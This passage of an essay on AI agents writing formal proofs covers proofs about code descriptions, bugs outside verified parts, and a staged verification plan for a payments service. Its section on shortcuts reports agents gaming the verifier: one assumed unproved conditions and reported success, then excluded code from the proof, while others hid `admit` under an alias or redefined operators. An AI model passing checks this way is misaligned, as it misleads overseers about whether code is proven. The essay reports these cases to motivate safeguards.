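The projects above proved properties of C code or machine code. An agent can also read a program, describe it in Lean or TLA+, and prove properties of the description. Tolmach and Klaus discuss a case from September 2026 in which Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents on Claude. A couple of short prompts led to 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, including race conditions, which appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order.

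The bugs were in the real code, and a developer could confirm each one there. The proofs covered only Claude's description of the code. The following example shows how the two can differ:

```ts
function findMax(items: number[]): number {
  let best = 0;
  for (let index = 1; index < items.length; index++) {
    if (items[index] > items[best]) best = index;
  }
  return best;
}
```

If an agent describes this function in Lean with a list of integers, it can prove that no item is larger than the one at the returned position. But TypeScript's `number` type also includes `NaN`, the result of invalid arithmetic such as 0 divided by 0, and every comparison with `NaN` is false. So `findMax([NaN, 3])` returns 0, the position of the `NaN`, although the list contains a 3. The proof is valid for integers, but it doesn't apply to this call.

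If a faulty description of the program leads the agent to a bug that doesn't exist, a developer wastes some time trying to reproduce it. The same fault does more harm if the team treats the proof as a guarantee, because it gives them false confidence. Cherny's result is therefore good evidence that formalising code finds bugs with little effort, but it is no evidence that the SDK is now free of them.

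Tolmach and Klaus describe two ways to connect a description to the code. The stronger is a mechanical translator with a proof that it translates each construct correctly, as the CompCert project provided for a C compiler. Correcting a mistake in a translation rule also corrects every program that used the rule. If a language model does the translating, someone has to find its mistakes separately in each program. The other way, which takes less work, is to run the description and the original program on the same generated inputs and compare the results, as Anthropic and Theorem did with the two Python interpreters. For `findMax`, this would expose the problem only if the inputs included `NaN`.

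In April 2026, Don Syme, the designer of the programming language F#, presented Lean Squad, which uses AI agents to add specifications and proofs to ordinary repositories. Of the projects here, it most resembles a type migration, because the proofs accumulate in a codebase that people are still developing. Lean can't reason about Python or TypeScript source directly, so a proof in such a repository is about a Lean version of the code, and it applies to the original only as far as the translation is accurate. For some Rust code, existing tools produce the Lean version mechanically. Elsewhere, a team should ask who or what wrote the Lean version, and how anyone would notice if the code changed and the Lean version didn't.

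### Bugs around verified code

Even a proof about the real code leaves some parts out. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in those parts of IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, three systems that have machine-checked proofs and keep data consistent across several machines. They reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

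"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. The study found no bugs in the verified protocols in more than eight months of searching.

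The proofs were valid but rested on false assumptions. Chapar's proof, for instance, assumed that the network delivers each message at most once, but the system's network protocol can deliver a message twice. One of the bugs in the tools let a prover crash count as a successful proof. A team could find the first kind of bug by sending messages twice, and the second by giving the tool a false statement and checking that verification fails.

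*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by the blogger kirancodes, describes a similar recent case. Kirancodes fuzzed a version of zlib written and verified in Lean and found two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program depends on, so a bug there can affect programs unrelated to zlib.

This is much weaker evidence than Fonseca and colleagues' study, since it concerns one program and one person's search. But both found mistakes in what surrounded the proof and none in the code the proof covered. Finding none there also counts in favour of the proofs, because fuzzers usually find memory errors in ordinary C libraries.

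Proofs about machine code should remove some of these bugs. A proof that the compiled zlib program never crashes would have to cover Lean's runtime too, so an attempt to write one would fail at the overflow. Other assumptions on Leip's list would remain, including that the kernel grants every request for memory and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. Both can be false on a busy server. Run-time checks at the boundary can catch some violations, but a program can't easily check that its processor behaves as described.

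Fonseca and colleagues responded by testing the assumptions. They built a toolkit that focuses on the places where verified and unverified code meet, and it could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. This is a good reason for a team with limited time to move tests to the edges of verified code as the proofs spread, and to write down each proof's assumptions in a testable form.

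## Differences between types and proofs, and a phased plan for agent-written code

Type migrations are the closest precedent for gradually adding proofs to a codebase that agents are still changing. They are a poor guide in some respects, mainly because writing a specification requires something of people that writing a type seldom does.

### Types describe code, specifications describe its purpose

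An agent can usually add types without asking anyone, because a type mostly describes what the code already does. When Magalhães and colleagues ran the type checker Pyright on their sample of Python libraries, it inferred types for 92.7 percent of the unannotated parameters, return values and variables.

A specification can't be derived from the code in the same way, because it has to differ from what the code does when the code is wrong. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. For `[1, 2, 3, 2, 4]`, the person might want either `[1, 2, 3, 4]`, with one copy of each number, or `[1, 3, 4]`, without any number that appears twice. A program for either version takes a list of integers and returns one, so both have the same type. A specification has to distinguish between them, and only the person who made the request knows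 which is right.

Specifications also take more effort to write. *The Specification Spectrum* argues, without measurements, that a complete specification of a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application. Engineers at Datadog, a company that sells monitoring software, had agents build two large systems, one compatible with the database Redis and one with the streaming service Kafka. In *Closing the verification loop* (Keles, Menon and colleagues), the engineers roughly estimate that stating explicit invariants takes two to three times the mental effort of writing the code.

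Weak, general properties, such as the absence of run-time errors, require much less from people than a full specification of what a program should do. The comparison with types therefore works well for these properties but badly for full specifications.

### What an edit breaks

Most type annotations outlast the code around them, since programmers can rewrite a function's body without touching its first line. Proofs are more closely tied to the body. Suppose an agent tidies `find_max` by moving the comparison into a function of its own:

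```python
def larger(items: list[int], best: int, index: int) -> int:
    return index if items[index] > items[best] else best
```

One annotated line satisfies mypy. The same edit breaks the Dafny proof of `FindMax`, because Dafny knows nothing about a called method except its specification. The new method needs one:

```dafny
method Larger(a: array<int>, best: int, index: int) returns (r: int)
  requires 0 <= best < a.Length && 0 <= index < a.Length
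  ensures r == (if a[index] > a[best] then index else best)
```

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured this kind of breakage in Lean. They made small edits to programs from the Verina benchmark, had Lean prove that each edited program still gave the same results, and then reran the old proof unchanged. After edits that moved code into a helper function, an average of 4.3 percent of the human-written proofs still worked, compared with between 13.3 and 26.8 percent for three AI provers. Other edits broke fewer proofs. When they swapped the two branches of an `if` and negated its condition, two-thirds of the human proofs and at least 87.5 percent of the AI proofs still worked.

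Most of the broken proofs were easy to fix. Adding the new helper's name to one line fixed 109 of the 139 failures where it was tried. But the programs were short, and none of the edits changed what a program does. A payments service that starts to accept a second currency needs a new specification as well as a new proof.

Agents can do larger repairs too. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that corrects faults in a compiler and then updates the compiler's correctness proof to match. Whether old proofs help with new ones is less clear. In *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026), GPT-6 Astra proved an updated component on its first response in 12 of 24 attempts with the old proof and 5 of 24 without it. However, the gap in completed proofs came from a single component,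 whose old proof also showed how the verifier handles text patterns. The gap closed once the model had that information without the old proof.

Repairing a broken proof now mostly takes an agent's time, so this difference from types matters less than it used to. But every edit that breaks a proof gives the agent a new reason to weaken the specification.

### Cheap labour and easy shortcuts

Dropbox, Yelp and most of the other companies were short of engineers' time, and much of what they learned was about persuading busy people to annotate code. Agents remove a good deal of that problem. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes how Claude Code produced a 7,800-line proof about a compiler in about four days, when a comparable proof had taken several months by hand. The agent had the earlier proof as a model, and it needed a person to explain the reasoning in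 a few places where it got stuck.

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, reports a similar saving at the German security firm secunet. Agents wrote encryption and network software in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language with its own verifier. Supervising the agents on one encryption scheme took about six hours, while a junior developer took about six weeks to do similar work. Philipp estimates that supervision took 20 to 40 times less effort than verification by hand, but warns that this rests on a single comparison. In most of the software, the agents proved only that the code was free of run-time errors.

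Agents reduce the human work of verification, but they aim to pass the check, which they can sometimes do without proving the code. Early in the secunet project, an agent couldn't prove some conditions, so it used SPARK's version of `assume` to have them accepted without proof and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent began marking whole sections of code as outside the proof. Philipp couldn't ban that marker, because code that handles network connections legitimately needs it.

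Programmers also wrote `any` and suppression comments when in a hurry, but their colleagues could search for those. Agents' shortcuts can be harder to find. *TLA-Verus* (2026) lists several for Verus, including importing `admit`, which accepts a goal without proof, under the name `shh`. Ye and colleagues guard against a subtler one in Lean. An agent can define its own "less than" for decimal numbers and give it a higher priority than the standard one. Lean then uses the new meaning throughout the repository, including in specifications the agent never opened. A company that relied on engineers' good habits to limit `any` will need automatic checks for these shortcuts.

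### Whether to skip the stages

Kleppmann doesn't discuss gradual adoption directly, but gives the strongest reason to skip it. Most software goes unverified because people expect the bugs to cost less than the proofs. If agents make proofs much cheaper, many more programs become worth verifying at once. Kleppmann thinks people could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. On this view, Dropbox went slowly because it was short of labour, so a company with agents has no reason to copy it.

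In one of Philipp's bugs, an agent wrote the SSH code that derives encryption keys and put two of the four inputs in the wrong order. The verifier proved every condition it was given, but no one had specified the order of the inputs. The two computers still connected, and then the first encrypted message failed against OpenSSH, the standard implementation. Kleppmann expects writing specifications to be far quicker than writing proofs by hand. That is probably right for each module, but a company that verified 100 modules in a week would still have 100 specifications to read.

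Those who favour stages have a precedent in SPARK itself. AdaCore, which develops SPARK, ran trials with the electronics company Thales and found that projects could adopt verification in stages, even for existing code. Their 2016 guidance, summarised in SoS-VO's *Levels of Software Assurance in SPARK*, has five levels:

| Level | What the project establishes |
|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset |
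| Bronze | The program never reads a variable before setting it, and data flows as declared |
| Silver | No run-time errors |
| Gold | Key properties of the program |
| Platinum | Everything the program should do |

AdaCore's *New SPARK Adoption Guidance Published* recommends SPARK's Bronze level for as much of the code as possible and Silver for critical software. AdaCore sells the SPARK tools. The trials predate coding agents, so they show only that the stages suited human programmers.

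Working in stages also lets weak checks find mistakes in strong specifications, whoever does the work. Lahiri points out that tests can validate a postcondition, which can then guide the search for loop invariants. DiVincenzo and colleagues describe a programmer who swaps two branches in the definition of a well-formed list. A conventional verifier gives only unhelpful messages at first, whereas run-time checks can expose the mistake early. Datadog's engineers added their checks in layers, each after something had slipped past the layer below, and they still use the lightest check that could expose a given fault.

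The main argument against stages is that projects stop partway. Coverage was flat in most of the Python libraries that Asare and Nadi traced. A company that stops at "no run-time errors" would have shipped the SSH bug. Agents may help because they don't lose interest, but someone still has to ask for the next stage.

A more pessimistic view is that specifications will remain the bottleneck whatever order a company chooses. Lahiri calls validating them the central problem, since only the user can say whether a specification is right. A developer at the software consultancy Tweag (2026) tried writing only specifications and leaving all the code to a language model. The developer found the model's proofs promising but doubted that this was an efficient way to program, and acknowledged that it was one small experiment.

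Tools can reduce the burden, at least for small functions. Lahiri describes testing a specification on examples, as Agarwal and colleagues did, but with wrong answers made by altering correct ones. The test found a fault in a specification that expert reviewers had rated strong. The specification required every item in the result to appear in both input lists, so an empty result always satisfied it. In another experiment, a tool called TiCoder showed 15 professional developers the inputs on which candidate programs gave different answers and asked which answer they wanted. The share of AI-written code they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 percent.

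Whether this works for a whole service is unknown. But the evidence suggests that the stages should ration people's attention to specifications, because proof labour is no longer the main constraint. Most of that attention should go where a mistake would do the most harm.

### How many calls 40 modules cover

Suppose that agents write a payments service of 100 modules, and that 40 of them have been verified. A call gets the full benefit of the proofs only if the modules on both sides of it are verified. If the company picks the 40 at random and every module makes and receives the same number of calls, the share of such calls is:

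```
caller verified    40 / 100 = 0.40
callee verified    40 / 100 = 0.40
both               0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16
```

Forty percent coverage therefore protects about 16 percent of the calls. (Leaving out calls from a module to itself, the exact figure is 15.8 percent.)

Real services aren't so even. Suppose that ten modules, such as the ledger and the code that looks up accounts, receive 60 percent of all calls, and that the company makes sure they are among the 40:

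```
calls to the ten busy modules             0.60
calls to the 30 other verified modules    0.40 × 30/90 = 0.133
calls to any verified module              0.733
of these, calls from a verified module    0.40 × 0.733 = 0.293
```

The share rises to about 29 percent with the same number of proofs. This is the proof version of Dropbox's advice to annotate shared modules first. The full breakdown, including the case where the company leaves all ten out, is:

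| Which side is verified | Calls spread evenly | Ten busy modules included | Ten busy modules left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 16% | 29% | 7% |
| Called module only | 24% | 44% | 11% |
| Caller only | 24% | 11% | 33% |
| Neither | 36% | 16% | 49% |

The second row matters most for the plan. With the busy modules included, 44 percent of calls go from unverified code into verified code. If a run-time check tested the precondition on those calls, the called module's proof would apply to about 73 percent of all calls, including the 29 percent where both sides are verified.

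The advantage of starting with busy modules shrinks as coverage grows. To protect half of all calls on both sides, the company would need to verify 71 modules chosen at random, or 61 if it began with the ten busy ones. These figures also assume that verified modules are no more likely than others to call one another. Modules in the same part of a service usually call one another, so verifying one part at a time should protect more calls than estimated here.

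### Four stages for the payments service

The plan below is a proposal, and each published project covers only one or two of its stages. The plan orders its stages by how much people must decide in each one. "Owner" means the engineer responsible for a module.

| | 1. Types everywhere | 2. Run-time checks at boundaries | 3. No run-time errors in any module | 4. Full specification of the ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
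| Gate for each change | The strict type checker passes | Tests show that each check accepts valid calls and stops invalid ones | The verifier accepts the changed modules, and a full run follows each night | The proof passes against a locked copy of the specification |
| Limit on escape hatches | No `Any` in public functions, and the number of suppressions may not rise | Nobody removes a check without the owner's approval | Only exceptions on an approved list | None in the ledger, and a test for every outside assumption |
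| Who may change a specification | Agents, but the owner approves public types in the ten busy modules | Agents propose, the owner approves | Agents for internal functions, the owner for public ones | Two named people |
| What a person reads before relying on it | Public types of the busy modules, new suppressions | The preconditions and the log of failed checks | Public preconditions and the list of exceptions | The whole specification, every definition it uses, and the assumptions |

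**Types everywhere.** Agents can do nearly all of this work easily, though in Pohle's trial they suppressed most of the errors. If the company starts on the first day, it won't need a baseline. The plan limits `Any` because agents appear to write it more often than people do. Types can also express a little of what a payment means. If amounts have the type `Cents` instead of plain `int`, the checker rejects a call that passes an account number as an amount.

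Company accounts are good evidence that a large codebase can reach this stage. There is much less evidence that reaching it makes agents' code more correct, since the best result is Meta's four-point gain on its own well-annotated code. The better reason to start here is that the later stages depend on knowing what each function receives.

**Run-time checks at boundaries.** The function that moves money would begin like this:

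```python
def transfer(source: Account, dest: Account, cents: Cents) -> None:
    if cents <= 0 or source.balance < cents:
        raise ContractError("transfer")
```

The company could begin by only logging violations, as with Hack's soft annotations. It should also test each precondition and postcondition before any agent tries to prove it. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step workflow in which Claude Code writes the contract in step two, tests it on random inputs in step four, and doesn't run the verifier on the proof until step eight.

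Fonseca and colleagues' study of verified systems supports checking boundaries. Lahiri reports that postconditions written by language models caught one in eight of the real Java bugs in a standard collection. How much the checks would slow a payments service is a guess. Comparing two numbers takes far less time than a request to a bank, but a postcondition that examines every account could be too slow to run on each payment.

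**This stage requires proof that no module has run-time errors**, which is SPARK's Silver level. An agent could still cheat by writing a precondition that no call can satisfy, but the checks from the previous stage would stop the first real call, which is a good reason to put them first.

Agents can safely write the specifications of internal functions, provided they can't add unproved assumptions. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) explains that Verus checks every module against the contracts of the modules it depends on. If the outermost contracts stay fixed, a weak internal contract makes some proof fail and can't weaken the final claim. To keep agents from adding assumptions, *TLA-Verus* accepts a proof only if the agent has deleted nothing from the task and added no new way to bypass the verifier. An approved list of exceptions, like Hack's, would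 allow for the network code that Philipp had to leave out.

The evidence for this stage comes from encryption libraries and C programs, and it is a conjecture that ordinary business code will be as easy. The choice of language could also rule this stage out. Ada and Rust have established verifiers, but VeriPy, which checks unmodified Python code, is a research tool. It could handle one component of the web library Werkzeug only after an adjustment, and all four attempts to maintain that proof failed. Proofs can also be slow to run. A full run of Philipp's proofs takes hours, while Datadog's simulation tests take about five seconds, so agents could run tests of that kind after every edit and the full proofs overnight.

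**Full specification of the ledger.** An agent's first attempt at specifying `transfer` might look like this, where `old` means the value before the call:

```
transfer(source, dest, cents)
  requires cents > 0 && balance[source] >= cents
  ensures  balance[source] == old(balance[source]) - cents
  ensures  balance[dest]   == old(balance[dest]) + cents
  ensures  sum(balance)    == old(sum(balance))
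```

The specification has two faults. If a customer transfers money from an account to itself, the first two `ensures` lines require the same balance to go both down and up. No code can do that, so the proof fails and exposes the fault. The proof doesn't expose the second fault. A program that also moved $100 from a third account to a fourth would satisfy every line, because the total wouldn't change. Lahiri's test of altering correct results would find this fault only if it altered two accounts by opposite amounts, since the last line rules out a change to just one. The specification should instead require every other account to keep its balance.

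A tool can detect the first fault, but it can't choose the remedy. The company might reject transfers from an account to itself or let them through with no effect, and a tired supervisor might not notice which one the agent picked. Agents should therefore report such gaps without editing the specification. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026), about a compression library, shows that this can work. When a proof got stuck, the agent explained why the fact it needed didn't follow from the specification but was true of the C code. It then proposed a correction for the specification's owner to apply.

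The reading should be manageable. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026), a report on verifying a memory manager, found that the theorem statements and the definitions they mention are far shorter than the proofs. Verified statements may also help people understand the code. In a user study for *Viverra* (2026), a system that adds machine-checked assertions to AI-written C programs, people understood the programs better with the assertions. The two-reader requirement has no comparable evidence behind it and is borrowed from the common practice of having two people approve large payments.

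Careful readers will still miss things, so the ledger also needs a check that doesn't depend on its specification. OpenSSH provided such a check for Philipp's key derivation. A payments company can compare its ledger with the bank's statements every night, which would expose a wrong balance even if the code and the specification contained the same mistake and both readers had missed it.

The order of the stages is the least tested part of the plan. A company could test it by taking twenty modules straight to the third stage, taking twenty similar ones through the boundary checks first, and counting the faulty preconditions found in each group over the following months.
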